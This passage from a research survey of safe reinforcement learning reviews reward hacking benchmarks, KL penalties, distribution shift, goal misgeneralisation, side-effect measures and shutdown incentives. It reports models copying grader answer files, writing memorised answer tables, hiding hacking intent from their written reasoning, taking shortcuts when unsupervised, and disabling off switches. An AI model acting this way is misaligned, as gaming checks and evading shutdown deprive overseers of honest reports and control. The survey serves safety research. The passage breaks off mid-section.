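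*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models released up to 2025 on office-like computing tasks that they could solve honestly. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log file, which takes about eight steps. Instead, it found a file of answers intended for the grading program and copied them, in two steps. Rates of such behaviour ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned mainly by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its basic design and initial training but learned mainly from examples, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models also differ in other parts of their training, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

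Protecting the grading files and checking each step more strictly cut the average rate of shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in the share of tasks solved. But every model took shortcuts more often on harder versions of the tasks. The rate for o3, for example, rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Thaman concludes that models take shortcuts more often when the honest solution takes more work.

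A model's written reasoning does not always reveal reward hacking. Khalifa and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a reasoning model first learned to rewrite grading scripts openly. Under stronger optimisation, it kept hacking, but its written reasoning no longer showed that it intended to.

The gap between passing tests and working software can widen as programming projects grow. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 projects, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combined those features. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised answers instead of a compiler. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their pass rates on the visible and hidden tests grew with project size. In the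 worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which probably overstates the problem. As Khalifa and colleagues point out, a program can pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones because of ordinary mistakes. Zhao and colleagues also found larger gaps for weaker models, which fits that explanation. Whatever the cause, the software worked less well than its visible test results suggested.

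### Does staying close to a trusted policy help?

A common defence is to keep the agent close to a fixed *reference policy* whose behaviour people have already checked. A trust region, by contrast, moves with every update. Developers use this defence when they train language models on a reward learned from human judgements. The model maximises

E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where U is the learned reward, π₀ is the model before this stage of training and β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the learned reward is accurate for behaviour similar to that of π₀.

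*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that penalizing KL divergence from a reference policy can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim for it. In the paper, the learned reward is the true value V plus an error X. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies have an arbitrarily high learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but no more true value than the reference policy.

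The proof works by raising the probability of very large errors by a small amount. Suppose a software fault can add a million parcels to the delivery robot's log, and the reference policy triggers it once in a trillion shifts. A new policy triggers it once in 100,000 shifts and otherwise behaves the same. It logs an average of 10 more parcels per shift, but the KL divergence between the two policies, measured over whole shifts, is only about 0.00015. A heavy-tailed error distribution always includes even larger errors that a policy can exploit in this way. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 parcels, the same divergence would allow an average gain of less than 0.1 parcels per shift.

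The penalty works when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. As the designer relaxes the penalty, the true value increases, without limit if arbitrarily good outcomes exist. This result depends on independence, though. If the errors average zero at every level of quality but are large only for mediocre responses, the highest scores go mostly to mediocre responses, and selecting more strongly for a high score doesn't improve quality.

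Kwa and colleagues examined two learned reward models and found that the scores looked light-tailed, although they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts. They also note that training may not find the bad policies even if they exist. A designer can avoid heavy tails by using a bounded reward, but this doesn't prevent ordinary reward hacking. In *Countdown-Code*, for example, the reward was bounded because the test could only pass or fail, and the models still hacked it.

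### Visited states or chosen actions?

Small changes in an agent's actions can lead it to very different states, as the section on bounded updates explained. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a controller to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a reward that put too much weight on the price of insulin. It usually gave only slightly less insulin than the trusted controller, but the small reductions added up, and patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

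They therefore propose to penalise differences in how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. They also replace the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average ratio of new to old visit frequencies under the new policy, minus 1. The χ² divergence penalises behaviour that was rare under the old policy much more heavily. For the robot that exploits the software fault, it is about 100, whereas the KL divergence was 0.00015.

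If the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward under the trusted policy, they prove that

G_true ≥ (1/r) · (G_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Here G_true and G_proxy are the gains over the trusted policy in average reward per step, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the trusted policy. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the square root is 0.3. A proxy gain of 0.4 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. With a proxy gain of 0.2, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any true gain. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that nearly all penalties based only on differences in actions cannot give such a guarantee in general.

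The bound covers only policies that never do anything the trusted policy never does. If the delivery robot's trusted policy always hands over the parcel after scanning it, the log measures that policy's deliveries perfectly. But the bound doesn't cover a policy that scans the parcel and leaves without handing it over, because the χ² divergence is then infinite. A designer who enforces a finite limit on the divergence would rule that behaviour out.

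The table shows the true reward in four simulations, where higher is better. In the last one, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a spot from which all the plants appear to be watered.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Glucose control (thousands) | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
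| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without one, and the penalty on states and actions did better in all four cases. In pandemic control, however, that penalty closed only about a tenth of the gap between the trusted policy and one trained on the true reward. These results use the best penalty strength for each case, which a designer without access to the true reward could not be sure of choosing.

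Keeping an agent close to a reference policy always limits the reward it can gain. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports that a stronger KL penalty kept language models more similar to human writers but limited their reward, while removing the penalty increased reward but made the models less similar to human writers. How well the penalty protects against a wrong reward also depends on the reference policy. To cheat on 96% of problems, a model has to move by a KL divergence of about 13 per problem from a reference that cheats on one in a million, but only about 4 from a reference that cheats on 1.2%.

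### Can rewards and costs express every safety requirement?

For some requirements, there may be no correct reward or cost function to write down. Ray and colleagues, however, consider the range of constraints that cost functions can express "quite vast". They base this on the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that reward functions can describe everything we mean by goals and purposes, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto state in their textbook.

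The hypothesis is easiest to defend if a goal only specifies which behaviour is best. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Jan Leike and colleagues that any desired behaviour is optimal under some reward function, and give a version for ordinary rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. But learning agents rarely reach the optimum, so the reward's ranking of all the other policies also matters. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 result by David Abel and colleagues that ordinary rewards cannot produce every ranking.

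A very small example is enough to show this. Suppose the delivery robot parks in room A or room B each night and is equally likely to start in either. It has four simple policies: always go to A, always go to B, stay where it is, or switch rooms every night. There are 24 ways to rank these from best to worst. Skalse and colleagues calculated that, with γ = 0.5, reward functions can produce only 12 of them. The visit counts imply that for every reward function

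J(always A) + J(always B) = 1.5 · J(stay) + 0.5 · J(switch)

So no reward can rank both "always" policies above both of the others. But a designer might want this ranking if a technician has to know in advance where to find the robot and either room would do.

Limits on expected cost have a related weakness, however many cost functions the designer uses. If two policies each meet every limit, a robot that tosses a coin at the start to choose between them also does, because its expected cost is the average of theirs. Limits that allow both "always A" and "always B" therefore allow the coin toss, which leaves the technician not knowing which room to look in. Letting costs depend on the robot's whole history doesn't help, since the expected cost is still an average. Chance constraints have the same weakness, because a probability is the average of a quantity that is either 0 or 1. The designer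 can avoid the problem by choosing room A and attaching a cost to room B, but this forbids "always B", which would also have been safe.

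## Does a policy that was safe in training stay safe elsewhere?

Most of the guarantees so far hold for one Markov decision process, with one set of transition probabilities and the states the policy visits under them. If either changes, the same policy can have a very different expected cost, even though the cost function is still correct.

Suppose the delivery robot works in one corridor per shift. Its expected number of collisions is 0.001 in a familiar corridor and 0.2 in an unfamiliar one. If 1% of its shifts are in unfamiliar corridors, it averages 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.003 collisions per shift, far below its limit of 0.1. If the company then moves it to a building where half the corridors are unfamiliar, the average rises to 0.1005, just over the limit.

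Training gave the robot no incentive to prepare for this. Its training average was so far below the limit that a Lagrangian method would have set the collision penalty to zero. Even with a positive penalty, halving the collision rate in unfamiliar corridors would have lowered that average by only 0.001.

Researchers call such a change in conditions *distribution shift*. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) lists it among the reasons trained agents break their constraints, along with altered dynamics and too little exploration. Surveys often treat coping with it as a separate subject from safety. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, reserve "safety" for limiting costs and use "generalisation" for a self-driving car's ability to cope with a new city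 or season.

### Eight safe methods on new patients

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) measured how distribution shift affects agents that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients. Each agent was trained on one patient and tested on nine others, whose bodies respond differently to insulin in ways the agent cannot observe. Training episodes lasted one simulated day, and tests lasted seven. The aim was to keep blood glucose in the healthy range more than 80% of the time, with a score below 5 on a clinical risk index.

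| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
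| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patient, but none met either target on new patients. Under CPO, new patients spent about two and a half more hours a day outside the healthy range than the training patient did. The choice of algorithm also mattered less on new patients. The gap between the best and worst time in range shrank from 6.6 points to 3.6, excluding PCPO, which also failed on the training patient.

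Kwon and colleagues trained on one patient because data on individual patients are scarce in practice. This makes the test severe, and a developer with records from many patients would probably see a smaller drop.

### Requiring the limit in every plausible world

A *robust* constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) builds some of this variation into the problem. The designer specifies an uncertainty set 𝒫 of possible transition functions, and the cost limit must hold for all of them:

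maximise over π the minimum over P ∈ 𝒫 of J(π, P), subject to J_c(π, P) ≤ d for every P ∈ 𝒫

The set usually contains every model that is close to a nominal one P₀, such as a simulator:

D(P(· | s, a), P₀(· | s, a)) ≤ ρ for every state s and action a

where D is a distance between probability distributions and ρ is the radius of the set.

Robust CMDPs are harder to solve than ordinary ones. The duality theorem behind Lagrangian methods does not apply to them, so finding the right weight for cost may not solve the problem. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) also proves that a policy based only on the current state can be worse than one that considers the cost so far. Its algorithm therefore tracks how much of the cost limit remains. The algorithm also plans against an adversary that can switch models within the set at every step, so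 its guarantee also covers any fixed model in the set.

They prove that, with high probability, the policy exceeds the worst-case limit by at most ε after roughly

|S| · |A| · H⁵ / ε²

samples from the simulator, ignoring constants and logarithms. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and H is the number of steps in an episode. For 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and an excess of at most 0.01 collisions, the formula gives 10¹⁸ samples. The simulator must also be able to start from any state. A second method from the same year, in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025), needs a number of samples that grows as 1/ε⁴. Halving ε then takes 16 times as many samples instead of 4, and an error that depends on the size of the uncertainty set remains.

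The main limitation, which more data cannot remove, is that the set must contain the real world. Suppose people step out of a doorway in front of the robot with probability 0.001 in the simulator and 0.2 in the new building. The total variation distance between the two is 0.199, so a set with a smaller radius leaves out the new building, and the guarantee does not cover it. With a radius of 0.199, the robot has to plan for a probability of 0.2 at every doorway, including familiar ones, and it may have to stop delivering to stay within its limit. This pessimism comes partly from letting the model err independently for each state and action, which researchers usually do because, as Xu and colleagues note, the problem is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets.

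The choice of distance also affects which outcomes the set can include. With KL divergence, no model in the set can include an outcome that has zero probability in the simulator, however large ρ is. If the simulated robot never skids, it never skids in any model in the set. Total variation distance does allow new outcomes, but the adversary can then send the robot to any state with some probability. Ganguly and Ghosh acknowledge that their guarantee on reward may then be empty. It compares the agent with policies that meet the limit in every possible run, and there may be none.

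Robust CMDPs also assume that the agent observes its state correctly. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) addresses small input errors, caused by sensor noise or a deliberate attack, that can sharply reduce a trained policy's performance. Its method sets a minimum for the return under the worst such error. A robot trained this way would keep delivering when its camera is noisy, but the method doesn't limit its collisions.

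### Losing the ability or pursuing the wrong goal

An agent can fail in new conditions in two ways. It can lose an ability, as when a delivery robot in a new building misjudges distances and gets stuck or bumps into people. It can also keep its abilities but pursue the wrong goal, as when the robot drives skilfully but takes every parcel to the wrong place. The second failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*.

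*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the classic demonstration, an experiment with a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers later put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

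Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) produced correct behaviour by varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned the right goal by continuing to train on the altered levels without reward information.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test to separate the two failures. A policy with low reward counts as a case of goal misgeneralisation if assuming that it pursues some goal predicts its behaviour better than assuming that it follows a fixed rule without one. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to a policy that went to the goal's old location, and 7% to a policy that got stuck. The test requires a list of possible goals with a probability for each, which is hard to draw up for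 a complex agent.

They argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one can only cause accidents. For the delivery robot, incompetence is probably the greater danger, since collisions do more harm than misdelivered parcels. An action filter with an accurate model would also prevent collisions whatever goal the robot had learned. The argument is stronger for agents that can do more damage on purpose than by accident.

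### Why correct rewards and costs do not settle the goal

In CoinRun, the reward function was correct, unlike the faulty rewards in the previous section. But "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not favour either goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this *goal-environment ambiguity*, meaning that two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Which goal the agent learns then depends on which is easier to learn with its network and learning algorithm.

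Even when the costs are correct, training can leave it unclear what a policy has learned to avoid. Suppose everyone in the training building wears a yellow safety vest. A robot that avoids people and a robot that avoids yellow vests will have the same collisions there, so they receive the same costs and both stay within the limit. Their behavior differs only when a visitor arrives without a vest, because the second robot won't avoid that person.

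Training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal even when some training levels distinguish that goal from the right one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a true goal and a proxy goal that conflict in a share α of training levels. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 in each of those levels, and so at most α on average. If training stops within ε of the best possible average return, it can therefore stop at this policy when α is no larger than ε. Suppose α and ε are both 0.01, so the policy is within 0.01 of the best possible average return in training. If the goals conflict in 90% of levels after training, and the policy loses more than 0.5 in each of them, its average return will be more than 0.45 below the best possible.

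Their experiments used mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of training levels. The threshold was also about 10% in a task with keys and chests, but only about 1% in one where the cheese usually lay on a dish. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every task.

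Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent has the highest regret, meaning its return falls furthest short of the best possible policy's. A mouse that goes to the corner regardless of the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so an adversary that selects levels for high regret will keep choosing those. The researchers prove that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return under any mix of the levels considered.

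In the corner task, every version of the method found the right goal when 1% of the training levels were informative. The strongest version worked in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was informative, but it used a program that calculated the best possible return for each maze. When it used an estimate instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests task. The approach also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels and some way to generate them. For the robot, somebody would have to think of including people without vests, or build a simulator that can produce them.

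### What agents learn when the reward leaves a choice

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find an object of a given shape and colour in a maze. They then trained most of the agents again with a different object. They tested all of them in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects. The training did not specify how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, but the agents' choices were consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score, fitted to some of the pairs. In 90% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

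Shape influenced the choices more than colour did. Colour mattered more in one of the maze experiments by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The preferred feature therefore seems to depend on details of the task and the images. Brown and Young also found that agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second, even when the second goal lacked them. A developer who corrects a robot's goal with further training may thus leave part of the old goal in place.

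In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model to generalise badly. They first trained it to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The model adopted each character about half the time and scored 40% on both sets. They then used reinforcement learning on the A questions alone, rewarding correct answers. The model's accuracy rose to 63% on the A questions but fell to zero on the B questions.

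The two sets contained the same questions, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training had selected Alice, who earned more reward. In another experiment, with questions labelled by year, a model trained on 2025 questions underperformed on those from 2026 and 2027, and more training on 2026 did not help with 2027. A developer who retrained such a model after each failure would always be a year behind. The experiments show that this can happen, but the researchers put the two characters into the model themselves, so the results do not indicate how often it happens in ordinary training.

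If a model can recognise a test, its compliance in that test is also weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### When the cost estimate itself fails

Learned cost estimates can also fail in new conditions. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that distribution shift can invalidate what an agent has learned about how states and actions relate to its constraints. If the robot's cost network has learned to recognise yellow vests, it may predict 0.001 collisions in a corridor full of visitors without vests, where the true figure is 0.2. The robot would then drive too fast.

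CoinRun offers indirect evidence that learned estimates can fail in this way. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent's value estimates on 950 images were much higher near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. The policy had learned a goal that matched neither the coin nor these estimates. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although its value estimate was highest just before the wall. Cost estimates come from the same kind of training, so they could also track the wrong feature.

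One response is to adapt the predictions to each new situation. Kwon and colleagues added a shield that forecasts a patient's glucose up to two hours ahead for each of the agent's most likely recommendations. The shield learns several typical patterns of response and weights them using the patient's recent readings, so the policy needs no retraining. It makes an action much less likely if the forecast drops below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 above the clinical limit of 70. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the probability of the forecast being more than 10 mg/dL too high is at most α, then the probability that an action passing the check leads to a reading below 70 is also at most α.

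For new patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, the shield raised time in range by 13.5 points to 95% with CPO, and by 14.2 points to 93% with PPO-Lagrangian. The gains were smaller for patients without a pump, and with three of the algorithms these patients' glucose fluctuated more than it did without the shield. The proof also assumes that the forecasts remain accurate for new patients, the same kind of assumption that failed for the policies. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could violate this assumption.

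As a backup, the shield blocks all insulin and gives carbohydrates whenever glucose falls below 60, regardless of the forecast. But a shield made only of fixed rules often did worse than no shield. It corrected high glucose so aggressively that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, which raised glucose again.

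## Do these definitions cover side effects, shutdown and tampering with the reward?

The delivery robot can break vases, jam its stop button or disconnect the sensor that counts collisions and still stay within its limit of 0.1 expected collisions per shift, because none of these acts adds to the measured collisions. A defender of constrained learning can reply that the designers only left out some specifications, which existing methods could enforce once someone found a way to measure them. This reply is strongest for side effects, weaker for shutdown and weakest for tampering, because a tampering agent can corrupt the measurement itself.

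### A score the agent cannot see

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to test for such properties. It uses small grid worlds to illustrate eight safety problems. Each world has an ordinary reward function R and a *performance function* R\*, which scores the agent on what the designers want and which the agent never observes. In most worlds, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step.

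Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms for a million steps each: A2C, which learns on-policy, and Rainbow, an off-policy algorithm based on Q-learning. The table shows the worlds in which R and R\* differ.

| World | What R misses | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Disabling the switch is unwanted | A2C disabled it; Rainbow did not |
| Side effects | Pushing a box into a corner is irreversible (−10) | Both ignored whether the box could move back |
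| Absent supervisor | A shortcut is always wrong (−30), but R punishes it only under supervision | Both took it when unsupervised |
| Boat race | Only progress round the track matters | Both went back and forth over one rewarded tile |
| Tomato watering | Plants may only look watered | Both put a bucket over their heads, which made all the plants look watered |

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives exact scores for three of these worlds, including the one with the box. Pushing the box straight into the corner earns a visible score of 45 and a hidden score of 35, while the detour earns 43 on both. A gain of 2 visible points is therefore enough to make the agent give up 8 hidden ones.

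In the remaining worlds, R and R\* are the same, and the difficulty is scoring well at all. When the edge of a lava lake moved by one cell after training, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. In another world, both agents stepped into water more than 100 times while learning to cross an island, although they received their distance from the water as a safety constraint. Neither algorithm could use that signal, but a constrained method could have, so existing definitions do cover this problem.

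Leike and colleagues concede that it can seem unfair to judge an agent by a score it cannot see, but they reply that real reward functions are often wrong in this way. An agent that loses reward when it falls into lava has an incentive to improve, but a faulty reward function gives it no incentive to correct the fault.

### How to measure a side effect

A designer could add a cost for each broken vase, but would then have to list the plants, the paintwork and everything else in the building. A general measure would avoid the list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

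r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; bₜ₊₁)

Here b is a *baseline* state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The simplest choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's work on exploration. But once the robot has broken one vase, it can never get back, so the penalty is already at its maximum and breaking the other vases costs nothing more. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss over all states x:

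d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

where reach(s, x) is close to 1 if the agent can get from s to x quickly and 0 if it can never get there. Suppose the robot can drive anywhere and break any of ten vases, but cannot mend them. Ignoring travel time, breaking the first vase puts half of all states out of reach, because every state with that vase intact is gone. The second vase removes another quarter, and the tenth less than a thousandth. The measure does distinguish one broken vase from ten, but each further vase counts half as much as the last. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with human feedback, which brings back part of the work of specification.

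*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, asks how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ, and the agent learns an action value Qᵢ for each. The penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximises

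R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble what the designer wants. In a grid world with a crate, five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to stop the agent from pushing the crate into a corner. A broken vase or a wedged crate affects many goals, so protecting arbitrary goals tends to protect the intended one too.

In these tests, the agent never finished its task when the penalty weight λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue no auxiliary goal, so the scaled penalty for finishing was 1 and the net reward was 1 − λ.

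### Compared with what?

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to prevent changes that people make. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only had to walk to a goal, but with this baseline and either of the two measures above, it took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it.

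Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This leads to *offsetting*, where the agent undoes what it was rewarded for. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. After collecting its reward, the agent put the vase back on the belt, where it would fall and break.

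The *stepwise* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so the agent is penalized only once for each change and gains nothing by undoing it. The agent has to simulate what would happen after the action and after doing nothing to detect delayed effects, such as a vase later falling off a belt where the agent placed it.

Turner and colleagues tested several combinations in five grid worlds. The agent had to avoid getting a crate stuck, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

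| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, never-acted baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, no simulation | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
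| Attainable utility, stepwise, penalty for losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, full version | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The full version had a perfect model of its tiny world. The exact form of relative reachability also compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in grid worlds. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose β using the hidden performance score, which a real designer would not have.

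Doing nothing can also be an unsafe standard of comparison. If a car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. The crash would spill the passenger's coffee anyway, so the car gets no penalty for spilling it.

### Can a limit on side effects replace the penalty?

With a stepwise baseline, the penalty depends only on the current state and action, so it is a valid cost function. A designer could use it with any method for constrained problems. This is good evidence that side effects are one more thing to specify.

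The limit would have to allow some impact, however, because deliveries are irreversible too. Suppose each delivery has a measured impact of 0.01 and each broken vase 0.05. A limit of 0.5 per shift allows 40 deliveries and two broken vases, and the robot will break the vases if that saves time. A penalty has a similar weakness, since enough reward can outweigh it.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight λ while the agent is running, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. The adjustment uses conformal methods, which set thresholds from past errors. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable.

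An impact measure also covers only what the agent's description of the world includes. If the robot's state consists of its position, battery charge, parcels and the people nearby, breaking a vase doesn't change that state, so the calculated impact is zero.

### Why would a robot avoid its stop button?

Suppose the robot delivers 40 parcels in a full shift, and a technician stops it halfway through one shift in ten. These stops reduce its average return by 2 parcels per shift, to 38. If it can jam the button and lose only half a parcel by doing so, jamming raises its return to 39.5. The robot has this incentive even if it has no fear of being switched off and its reward function doesn't mention the button. A robot that expects only negative rewards would have the opposite incentive, to get itself switched off.

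*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out three requirements for handling shutdown: people can safely turn the agent off, the agent neither blocks nor triggers the shutdown mechanism, and it does its job well the rest of the time. A limit on collisions requires none of these. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that installing a kill switch is easy, and that the challenge is to train an agent that does not learn to avoid it.

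### Safe interruptibility

The best-known definition comes from Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. Their example is a robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions lower the average reward for going outside to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the designers consider the outdoor work more important.

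They treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. When operators interrupt the agent, it follows an interruption policy π_INT, such as "stop moving". Its behaviour in state s is then

θ·I(s)·π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a | s)

where I(s) is the probability that the interruption scheme calls for an interruption and θ is the probability that the call takes effect. A policy π is *safely interruptible* if, for every choice of I and π_INT, there is some schedule with θ rising to 1 under which

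V\*(hₜ) − V_π(hₜ) → 0

Here hₜ is the history so far, including all interruptions, and both values are calculated as if no more will follow. The agent must eventually act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

Q-learning has this property and Sarsa, a similar algorithm, does not. They move the estimate Q(s, a) towards different targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), using the best next action
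- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), using the next action the agent actually takes

If an operator forces the agent's next action, that action's low value enters Sarsa's estimate but not Q-learning's. In Orseau and Armstrong's proof, the discount factor γ is 0.5, and the agent can either earn 0.9 at every step or move to a state where it earns 1 per step but operators may interrupt it. Without interruptions, the options are worth 1.8 and 2. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the second option's value falls to 1.75 or less. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid the state where operators may interrupt it, while Q-learning still prefers that state. Sarsa no longer learns this avoidance if its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

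In the off-switch grid world, A2C disabled the switch and Rainbow did not, which is consistent with the theory. But Rainbow's result depended on a detail of its code, which made it learn from the action carried out rather than the one it had proposed. Ignoring future interference can also do harm. In another of the 2017 worlds, the agent could drink whisky for 5 points, after which it moved mostly at random. Rainbow drank it because Q-learning values actions as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards. A version with Sarsa's update learned to walk past the whisky.

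The proofs for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa assume a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action infinitely often. To let the agent explore enough, θ, the probability that it obeys an interruption, may have to rise slowly. One schedule in the paper is 1 − c/log t, with c at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions at step one million. A smaller c reduces this but slows exploration. The definition also doesn't require the agent to protect its button, so a safely interruptible robot may still crush the button if the button is on its quickest route.

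### The off-switch game

Orseau and Armstrong's agent ignores interruptions. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) look for an agent that has an incentive to let people switch it off. In their game, a robot is considering an action but does not know the action's value, U, to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

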